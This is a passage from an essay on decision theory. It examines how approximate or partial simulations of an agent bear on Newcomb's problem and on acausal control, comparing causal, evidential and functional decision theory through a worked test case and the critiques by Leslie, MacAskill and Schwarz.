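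In the coin model, there is one copy of the agent on heads and two on tails. A halfer gives tails a probability of 1/2 and splits it between the two copies, so the probability of being simulated is 1/4. A thirder puts the probability of being simulated at 1/3. With the usual amounts, both would one-box, because the expected payoff is higher by $249,250 for the halfer and about $332,667 for the thirder.

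The two rules can disagree when the prize is smaller. Suppose M is only twice K and the predictor is right 80% of the time. One-boxing then averages 1.6K and two-boxing 1.4K. The predictor can reach this accuracy by simulating the agent 60% of the time and otherwise filling the box at random. A halfer's probability of being simulated is 0.3, which makes two-boxing better by 0.1K. A thirder's probability is 0.6/1.6 = 0.375, which makes one-boxing better by 0.125K. In general, the thirder one-boxes when the predictor's accuracy r is greater than 1/2 + K/(2M), which is also the condition for one-boxing to have the higher average payoff.

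The argument therefore depends on Generalised Thirding, which makes an agent's probability of being in a given position proportional to the expected number of copies there. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that CDT with this rule always permits the policy with the best average payoff if the agent's choices are linked to its surroundings only through exact copies.

### Which problems simulations can represent

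Let F(p) be the probability that the predictor fills the box when the agent one-boxes with probability p. For the 75% predictor, F(p) = 1/4 + p/2. Cooper and colleagues show that, with two acts, a fixed number of simulations can represent a predictor exactly if F is a polynomial and F(p) is strictly between 0 and 1 whenever p is. The only other predictors that can be represented this way are the one that always fills the box and the one that never does.

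For example, no set of simulations can reproduce F(p) = 4p(1 − p), which is 0 for an agent that always two-boxes and 1 for an agent that follows a fair coin. Since F(0) = 0, the predictor must leave the box empty if every simulation two-boxes. But simulations of a coin-tosser will sometimes all two-box at once, so the box would sometimes be empty and F(1/2) could not be 1.

If F has no sudden jumps, enough simulations can approximate it as closely as one likes. If F also has a definite slope everywhere, Cooper and colleagues need no simulations. Under their rule, Generalised Generalised Thirding, the agent gives more weight to the possibility of being the predictor's model the more strongly the prediction responds to small changes in p. CDT then permits exactly those policies at which the average payoff does not slope upwards towards either act. These include peaks, but also the bottoms of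 dips, where the payoff is level too.

The policies CDT permits always include the best one, but they can also include bad ones. In one of the paper's examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin whose behaviour she can treat as a majority vote among three simulations of herself. The best policy is to cooperate with probability 0.88. CDT permits this, but it also permits her never to cooperate, or to cooperate with probability 0.36, which is the worst policy.

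This method can fail when the prediction jumps at some probability of one-boxing. For example, the predictor described earlier fills the box whenever the probability of one-boxing is at least 95%. An agent that one-boxes 96% of the time could two-box slightly more often without changing the prediction, so two-boxing looks better until the probability of one-boxing falls to 95%. Cooper and colleagues prove that, for some problems with jumps, CDT does not permit the best policy under any rule for dividing belief that gives some probability to being any exact copy that may exist and none to positions that cannot occur.

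They also assume that every copy makes its own independent random draws, and show that they cannot drop this assumption. In the Adversarial Offer, for example, suppose the seller runs one simulation of a buyer who buys with probability b and picks either box with equal probability. If the simulation draws its own random bits, the buyer averages b(2 − 1.5b) dollars. This is highest at b = 2/3, which is the probability he chooses if he follows CDT with Generalised Thirding, and he gains about 67 cents a round. If the simulation reproduces his bits, the causal calculation is the same as long as he has not computed the bits, so he still buys two-thirds of the time. But the box he picks is now always empty, so he loses about 67 cents a round. In Newcomb's problem, shared bits do not change a policy's average payoff.

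### Simulators that leave out the random bits

Suppose a simulator runs the agent's whole program but has no time to compute the remote digits of pi that decide when the agent explores, so it uses made-up digits instead. By Aaronson's definition, this run is not quite the agent, because it cannot predict the agent's individual random choices. But the causal argument requires only that the agent might be in such a run and that the run determines the prediction. One-boxing is still better by $499,500, although the box's contents are independent of the digits the real agent uses. A learner that compares the payoffs of its acts would two-box against this simulator.

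The agent might notice the substitution by checking a digit. A simulated agent that found a false digit would know it was simulated and should one-box, while the real agent would find a correct digit and could safely two-box. The real agent would then win $1,001,000, and the predictor would be wrong every time. Neal says that, in general, a predictor will not be very accurate if its simulations can tell that they are simulations. The simulator therefore has to falsify the result of the check as well. If the agent gets its bits from a physical device, there is nothing to check.

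A cruder simulator might run only the part of the program that compares past payoffs and picks the habitual act. Simulated runs would then never explore, so an agent that finds itself exploring can conclude that it is real and should two-box. In 10,000 rounds there are 10,000 simulated runs, 9,900 real choices from habit and 100 real explorations. An agent acting from habit therefore has a probability of about 50.3% of being simulated and should one-box. Following both rules earns an average of $1,000,010 a round.

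LICDT, which evaluates acts using its exploratory rounds, learns the opposite habit from the same game. It records payoffs only from rounds in which it was certainly real and could not affect the prediction, so it has no evidence about what its choice does inside the simulator.

A predictor could instead look up the agent's most common recent act, without running any of the agent's program. While the habit lasts, this predictor makes the same predictions as the simulator and is right 99% of the time. But nothing in it reasons as the agent does, so the agent knows that it is real, and a short-sighted CDT agent two-boxes. Wolfgang, a commenter on Aaronson's post, similarly suggested that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether a player had accepted it. Such a player could then two-box and win both prizes, as long as the predictor did not foresee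 the change of mind. Aaronson's claim that prediction requires a full copy is plausible for a player who might base her choice on any memory, but not for a program that only compares two averages.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that behaves exactly as it does, whether or not that thing is a simulation, so that both predictors are treated alike. But the facts then no longer determine how many copies there are, because a predictor modelled as one simulation can equally be modelled as two, one of which it ignores. Modelling it as two raises the agent's probability of being simulated from 1/2 to 2/3 but halves the average effect of a simulated choice, so the recommendation stays the same. The probabilities now reproduce the best policy without expressing a belief about where the agent might actually be.

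## What approximate simulation implies for acausal control

A player who is sure she is not a simulation may still think that her choice settles what the predictor found when it simulated her. Philosophers disagree about whether she has this acausal control even when the simulation is perfect. When it is imperfect, anyone who believes in such control also has to explain how much of it remains.

A version of the earlier 10,000-round example is a test case for the main positions. The agent makes a habit of whichever act has paid more on average, but uses remote digits of pi to pick 1% of rounds in which it takes the other act. The predictor learns the habit by running the agent's comparison of payoffs, but has no time to compute the digits. It fills the opaque box if the habit is one-boxing and leaves it empty otherwise.

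### Doubles in a mirrored universe

Leslie, in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, imagines a symmetric, deterministic universe in which he faces an exact double, as if in a mirror. If Leslie kills a bird with a stone, the double kills one too. By throwing, Leslie makes it certain that the double throws, and he calls this "quasi-causation". He does not cause the second death, since the double's hand throws the second stone.

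Quasi-causation works in both directions, because the double equally ensures Leslie's throw. It can also work backwards in time. If a fast computer model of a player has already made its choice, her later choice quasi-causes the model's earlier one, which causes the predictor, by ordinary causation, to fill the box or leave it empty. But quasi-causation applies only to behaviour. If twins share a gene that causes both smoking and a disease, one twin's smoking may quasi-cause the other's smoking, but not the gene or the disease. This is how Leslie would distinguish Newcomb's problem from Nozick's example of the scholar with the fatal gene.

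Leslie is glad to find the universe deterministic, because quantum randomness would make him partly "a puppet pulled by the strings of Chance". He concedes that nobody could build such a double of a real person. Scanning a brain in enough detail would probably destroy it, tiny errors would grow quickly, and there may not yet be any fact about what the brain's particles will do. But he argues that crude doubles are enough. Suppose two prisoners each get a million minutes of freedom if both stay silent, and a prisoner who confesses alone gets one minute more. Leslie calculates that silence is the better choice if one prisoner's act predicts the other's slightly more than 50.00005% of the time.

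He also claims that the source of the errors makes no significant difference. One computer might mispredict him 8% of the time because of random voltage changes, and another because its model of him is crude. The test case shows that this is not always true. Suppose that confessing alone is worth an extra thousand minutes, and that an agent habitually stays silent but confesses in 8% of rounds, chosen by digits of pi. Both computers are right 92% of the time:

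- The first computer reproduces the digits but suffers voltage errors. Confessing earns an average of 81,000 minutes and silence 920,000.
- The second computer cannot compute the digits and always predicts silence. Confessing earns 1,001,000 minutes and silence 1,000,000.

The two kinds of error are equivalent only if the crude model is equally reliable for both acts. Leslie could answer that the digits determine the exploratory acts, so those acts are not really the agent's own choices. His definition supports this, because it requires the two behaviours to be alike because the agent and its double are similar in some way. The predictor shares the agent's comparison of payoffs but not its digits. On this reading, the agent quasi-causes the prediction by adopting its habit, and its exploratory acts quasi-cause nothing.

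### A computation in two places

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) explains control through a shared computation. In its example, two calculators on opposite sides of the globe both work out 6288 + 1048 and display 7336. Neither causes the other's display, but both displays depend on the same mathematical function, a relation the paper calls subjunctive dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are only correlated, because one could have been green without changing the colour of the other.

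An agent following FDT considers what would happen if its decision function had a different output. It imagines changing everything that depends on that output, including the predictor's model of the agent, and holds the rest fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if the model is imperfect or the agent is random, the dependence is "weakened, but not eliminated". In their worked example, a separate chance event makes the predictor wrong 1% of the time, whichever act the agent chooses. One-boxing is then worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, as under EDT.

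In the test case, the predictor is wrong exactly when the agent explores, so this calculation does not apply. FDT's advice here depends on which output the agent imagines changing.

| Output that the agent imagines changing | Does the prediction change? | One-boxing is worth | Two-boxing is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The comparison that sets the habit | Yes | $1,000,010 | $990 |
| The whole program's act this round, with a one-boxing habit | No | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
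| The whole program's act this round, with a two-boxing habit | No | $0 | $1,000 |

The first row includes the 1% of rounds in which the agent does the opposite of what the comparison recommends. In that row one-boxing earns $999,020 more than two-boxing, while in the other rows two-boxing earns $1,000 more. The first row is probably closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares intend, since the predictor runs the comparison. Their decision function also takes the agent's observations as an input. If the agent treats a digit of pi as an observation, then a digit that triggers exploration is an input on which the predictor never ran the function. FDT can then recommend two-boxing on that input and one-boxing on all others.

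Yudkowsky and Soares's theory still needs a diagram of what depends on what. They take the diagram as given, and say that working it out from observation and experiment may be the theory's largest open problem. An agent that experiments only by exploring will not find the dependence in the first row, because the prediction stays the same whenever it explores.

Demski and Garrabrant left open how an agent's control over its copies should weaken as their "logical correlation" with it falls. In the test case, it is not clear which correlation to use. The act and the prediction have a correlation of 0.98 over equal periods of both habits, but zero within any one period. For an exact simulator with 1% noise in its output, the correlation is also 0.98 over both periods, but still about 0.7 within each. A single measure of similarity between agent and predictor would therefore not capture this important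 difference between the predictors. It seems more promising to ask which features of the agent's behaviour the prediction depends on. In the test case, it depends only on the habit, not on the digits.

### Copies that differ in small ways

Perhaps the most persuasive argument for acausal control involves a copied program that cares only about its own money. Someone copies a deterministic program and later runs both copies far apart on identical inputs. Each copy can either send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000 for itself. Because the copies must act alike, either both send and each gets $1,000,000, or both keep and each gets $1,000. A CDT agent keeps the $1,000, since its choice has no causal effect on what the other copy sends. To anyone who finds this absurd, each copy seems to control the other's act by choosing its own.

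The program also seems to control part of the past. Its code and state on Monday already fixed what it would do with Friday's inputs. By sending the money on Friday, it makes it true that Monday's program would send the money. This does not change the past, because there was never a time when Monday's program would have done anything else. But a deterministic agent cannot change the future in that sense either, and people still say that it controls what it does next.

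The argument does not require perfect copies. The copies might wear different coloured hats, or copying might introduce a few errors, but if their choices remain strongly correlated, each still has reason to take the correlation into account. However, the sense of control is strongest when the copies match in everything, including their whims. Small differences between two minds may have little effect on an important decision but a large effect on an arbitrary one.

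Suppose the agent practises with play money before facing the real boxes, choosing on a whim or by digits of pi. An exact simulator would match every choice, so the agent would seem able to fill the box at will. The predictor in the test case would fail to match these arbitrary choices, and the agent might conclude that it has no control. But the prediction would still follow any habit the agent adopted after carefully comparing its options. The practice rounds therefore don't show how well the predictor foresees serious decisions, which is what the agent needs to know.

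On a more cautious view, the decision algorithm, rather than the whole person, controls the prediction. A predictor might be able to tell that you will one-box but have no idea what you would draw if someone handed you a pencil. Such a predictor has reproduced the reasoning that settles your choice of boxes and very little else about you. Similarly, two strangers facing the same simple game may reason their way to the same move. Their shared reasoning settles both moves, but neither person controls the other. On this view, the comparison in the test case controls the prediction, and the digits are a further detail about the agent, like the drawing.

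This view also suggests a way to handle unreliable predictors. Suppose a predictor follows the agent's reasoning correctly 95% of the time and otherwise guesses at even odds, making it right 97.5% of the time. Its prediction must match the agent's choice when it follows the reasoning correctly, but doesn't depend on the choice when it guesses. On average across the two cases, one-boxing earns 0.95M − K, or $949,000, more than two-boxing.

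The test case needs a different division. The agent should separate the rounds by their digits, not by whether the predictor is right, because that depends partly on the act. If the habit is one-boxing, for example, two-boxing guarantees that the predictor is wrong. In 99% of rounds, the comparison determines both the prediction and the act. In the other 1%, it determines the prediction and the agent does the opposite. Averaging the two cases gives the earlier figure of $999,020 in favour of a one-boxing habit.

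The weak point is the choice of what counts as the agent's algorithm. The rule for exploring is also part of the program and helps determine what the agent does. If "the algorithm" just means whatever part the predictor reproduces, then the algorithm controls the prediction by definition. An agent deciding what to do needs an independent way to identify the part of itself that is making the decision.

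### What random trials can detect

The proposed law of logical causality avoids this difficulty by relying only on evidence. If learning of an event would change the probability an agent assigns to its own act, the agent must treat the event as an effect of the act. The rule is meant for agents that know the state of their own deliberations. Such an agent already knows what its habits and motives indicate about what it will do, so an event that gives it further information must reflect either the act itself or the random bits that determine the act.

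Suppose the agent habitually one-boxes, and so gives two-boxing a probability of 1%. The rule then gives these results:

- Against the predictor in the test case, the box is always full, so learning that it is full leaves the probability at 1%. The prediction is not an effect of the act.
- Against an exact simulator, learning that the box is empty raises the probability of two-boxing to 100%. The agent must treat the prediction as an effect of its act.
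- If the predictor has time to compute one in every 500 of the digits that trigger exploration, an empty box still makes two-boxing certain. The prediction again counts as an effect, although it is wrong in 499 of every 500 exploratory rounds.

In the third case, two-boxing averages $999,000, so the agent continues to one-box. An agent that explores reaches the same conclusions for the same reason. Exploration randomises the act, as a clinical trial randomises treatment, so a link between the act and the prediction shows up only if the predictor can foresee some of the random bits.

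A small trial can understate what a policy would achieve. A trial that vaccinates 1% of a town measures how well the vaccine protects those people, but not how much less the disease would spread if everyone were vaccinated. Likewise, exploration measures the effect of two-boxing in 1% of rounds while the agent's usual choice stays the same.

The agent could instead randomise its habit, tossing a coin every 10,000 rounds to decide which habit to follow for the next 10,000. If the predictor can discover the current habit, the agent averages $1,000,010 a round in one-boxing periods and $990 in two-boxing periods. This reveals the dependence that exploring single acts missed. But if the predictor knows that the agent uses a coin and not how it landed, its predictions cannot track the habit. Two-boxing periods then average $980 a round more, and the agent learns nothing about what would happen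 if it always chose the same habit. However the agent randomises, it can discover only what depends on the random outcome.

Evidence can also mislead an agent into thinking it controls something it doesn't. In the earlier example of XOR Blackmail, an honest predictor sends a homeowner a letter if she has termites or would pay $1,000 on receiving it, but not both. If the predictor foresees even her exploratory acts, then in rounds where she gets a letter, she has termites exactly when she refuses to pay. Under the law of logical causality, she must treat the termites as an effect of refusing, so she pays, even though paying does not get rid of termites. If the predictor foresees only her habit, the letter gives her no such evidence and she refuses. A less exact simulator therefore protects the agent from blackmail, although it loses her a million in Newcomb's problem.

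### The line between simulating and predicting

Objections to FDT mostly concern the claim that some correlations involve control and others do not. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) points out that few predictors need to run anyone's algorithm. If Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, a predictor can do better than chance by asking where a player was born. On the most natural reading of FDT, the prediction is then merely correlated with the player's choice, so FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which was supposed to motivate the theory.

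MacAskill then argues that no sharp line separates the two kinds of correlation. Suppose a lesion makes people inclined to one-box and also leads, by some mechanical process, to money in their opaque box. FDT presumably recommends two-boxing. Now suppose the process includes someone who examines the lesion, predicts what each person will do and fills the boxes accordingly. FDT would presumably recommend one-boxing. We can imagine a series of examiners between these cases, each understanding slightly more than the last about what they are doing. Somewhere in the series, a tiny physical change would have to change what FDT recommends.

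A commenter who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* replies that decisions often change suddenly. If one hotel raises its price a cent at a time, at some point a traveller will switch to another. But at that point the two hotels are about equally good, so the choice hardly matters. By contrast, if an examiner either counts as running the agent's algorithm or doesn't, the advantage of one-boxing jumps from −$1,000 to nearly $1,000,000 as soon as the examiner counts. So the comparison with hotels works only if dependence comes in degrees.

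If the predictor computes a share q of the random digits that trigger exploration, the advantage of one-boxing over two-boxing is qM − K. As q goes from 0 to 1, this advantage rises steadily from −$1,000 to $999,000, with no arbitrary jump between approximate and exact simulators. It passes zero at the earlier threshold of 0.1%, where the agent is indifferent between the two choices.

Predictors that fall between simulating an agent and relying on statistics about her are harder to assess. Demski, in comments on MacAskill's critique, suggests that even a correlation with nationality might involve partial dependence. Perhaps 10% of Scots two-box because they grew up with the same fairy tale. If one of them imagines reasoning differently, she should perhaps imagine that the whole 10% would too. If the predictor goes by the majority of Scots, another 10% one-boxing would change the prediction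 if 45% already one-box, but not if only 30% do. Her control over the prediction would then depend on how many people share her reasoning and how close Scots are to an even split. This is a sensible way to make dependence a matter of degree, but nobody has explained how to decide which other Scots share her reasoning.

The test case raises the same question about a single program. FDT seems to recommend one-boxing against a predictor that runs the program's comparison of payoffs and two-boxing against one that only looks up a record of past acts, although both make the same predictions as long as the agent's habit lasts. Defenders of FDT could reply that the same program produced the record, so the record also depends on the program's output. This reply is plausible if the program was comparing much the same payoffs when the record was made, but less plausible if its inputs have since changed.

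MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about which algorithm a physical object runs. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and none wherever the ordinary one shows a minus sign. If the sign means "negative" in that country, the two calculators give opposite answers, but if it means "positive", they give the same answers in different notation. Nothing about the calculator's physical workings determines which reading is correct. One commenter replied that the calculators have the same structure, and that an agent can choose whichever interpretation matters for its problem, as it would if its simulation answered "une boîte" instead of "one box". Demski adds that anyone who thinks consciousness depends on computation already needs there to be facts about which computations occur.

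These replies deal with differences of notation, but they don't settle whether a simulation that omits the digits of pi runs the agent's algorithm. That depends on how much of the program counts as the algorithm.

### Supposing that a function had a different output

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects to supposing that a function has a different output for a given input. Its actual output is a mathematical fact, so a different one is impossible, just as 6288 + 1048 can't have a different sum. Mathematicians suppose falsehoods to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. If FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, then supposing that it recommended two-boxing would imply that the box was empty, that it held a million and that it contained a round square.

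Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people reason well about mathematical claims that may be false, such as unproved conjectures, and that an FDT agent needs only to work out how a predictor's answer would change. But being unsure whether a claim is true is different from supposing it true while knowing it to be false. Logical induction provides probabilities for claims whose truth is uncertain. Demski says that so far it has yielded only something closer to EDT, in which the agent treats its own output as evidence. He thinks the difficulty would be damning if some other theory could avoid it, but he doubts that any can.

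Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't suppose that it is the kind of agent who one-boxes. This supposition involves nothing impossible, because such agents could exist. It also works well in the test case, where an agent who habitually one-boxes finds a full box and averages $1,000,010. But Schwarz would not use it to defend one-boxing. In his view, if the box in front of you is empty, taking only that box would get you an empty box. He allows that people sometimes use "if" in a way that lets the past vary with the choice, but says that this reading becomes less natural as the predictor becomes less reliable.

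His procreation example shows what can go wrong if an agent claims control over too much. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He believes that his father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If FDT recommended against having children, his father would probably have had none. So FDT recommends that the man have children, although he already exists and will be miserable as a result.

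MacAskill makes a similar complaint with a case called Bomb. A player must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and taking the right one costs $100. A predictor, wrong once in a trillion trillion times, put the bomb there because it predicted that she would take the right box. Under FDT, she should take the left box and die, because a player who takes the left box would almost certainly have found no bomb in it. Demski replies that FDT should be judged by the odds before the prediction, when a policy of taking the left box saves $100 at almost no risk. This defends the policy but does not make it easier to believe that a player who can see the bomb controls whether it is there.

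Schwarz accepts that agents who cooperate with their twins often do well, but he would build such agents by changing what they care about. If each twin cares about the other's prison sentence as much as her own, then under CDT both should stay silent. This would not help in Newcomb's problem, where there may be no twin to care about, so Schwarz would still two-box.

### Whether correlation is enough

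Causalists can accept every figure in the test case without believing in acausal control. The agent's program existed before the prediction and caused both the prediction and the later act in the ordinary way. If the agent could choose its habit before the predictor examined it, choosing a habit of one-boxing would cause the box to be full. Once the predictor has finished, two-boxing pays $1,000 more. Nozick called the player's apparent power over the box an "illusion of influence". Leslie replies that this influence, like a fake diamond, is not the real thing but can still be useful.

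MacAskill proposes that CDT should judge acts and dispositions separately. In the test case, two-boxing is the better act by $1,000, and one-boxing is the better disposition by $999,020. These judgements are consistent, but a player who accepts both cannot fully act on them. If her disposition comes from deciding afresh in each round, and she always chooses the act CDT ranks higher, she has the worse disposition. She can have the better one only if something stops her from always choosing that act.

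Evidentialists require the agent's act to be evidence about the prediction, but do not require the agent to control it. They can also resist the standard counterexamples to EDT, such as the smoking lesion, where a person who notices a desire to smoke already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds nothing to it. But the same reasoning applies in the test case, where an EDT agent one-boxes only as long as it does not know its own habit. Yudkowsky and Soares criticise EDT for making an agent's choice depend in this way on what it already believes about itself.

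They also point out that an EDT agent may pay to avoid information. If the agent will learn its habit before choosing, the comparison will favour two-boxing and the predictor will leave the box empty, so the agent will average $990 a round. If it could remain ignorant, it would average $1,000,010. Before the predictor examines it, the agent should therefore be willing to pay up to $999,020 a round not to find out what it usually does.
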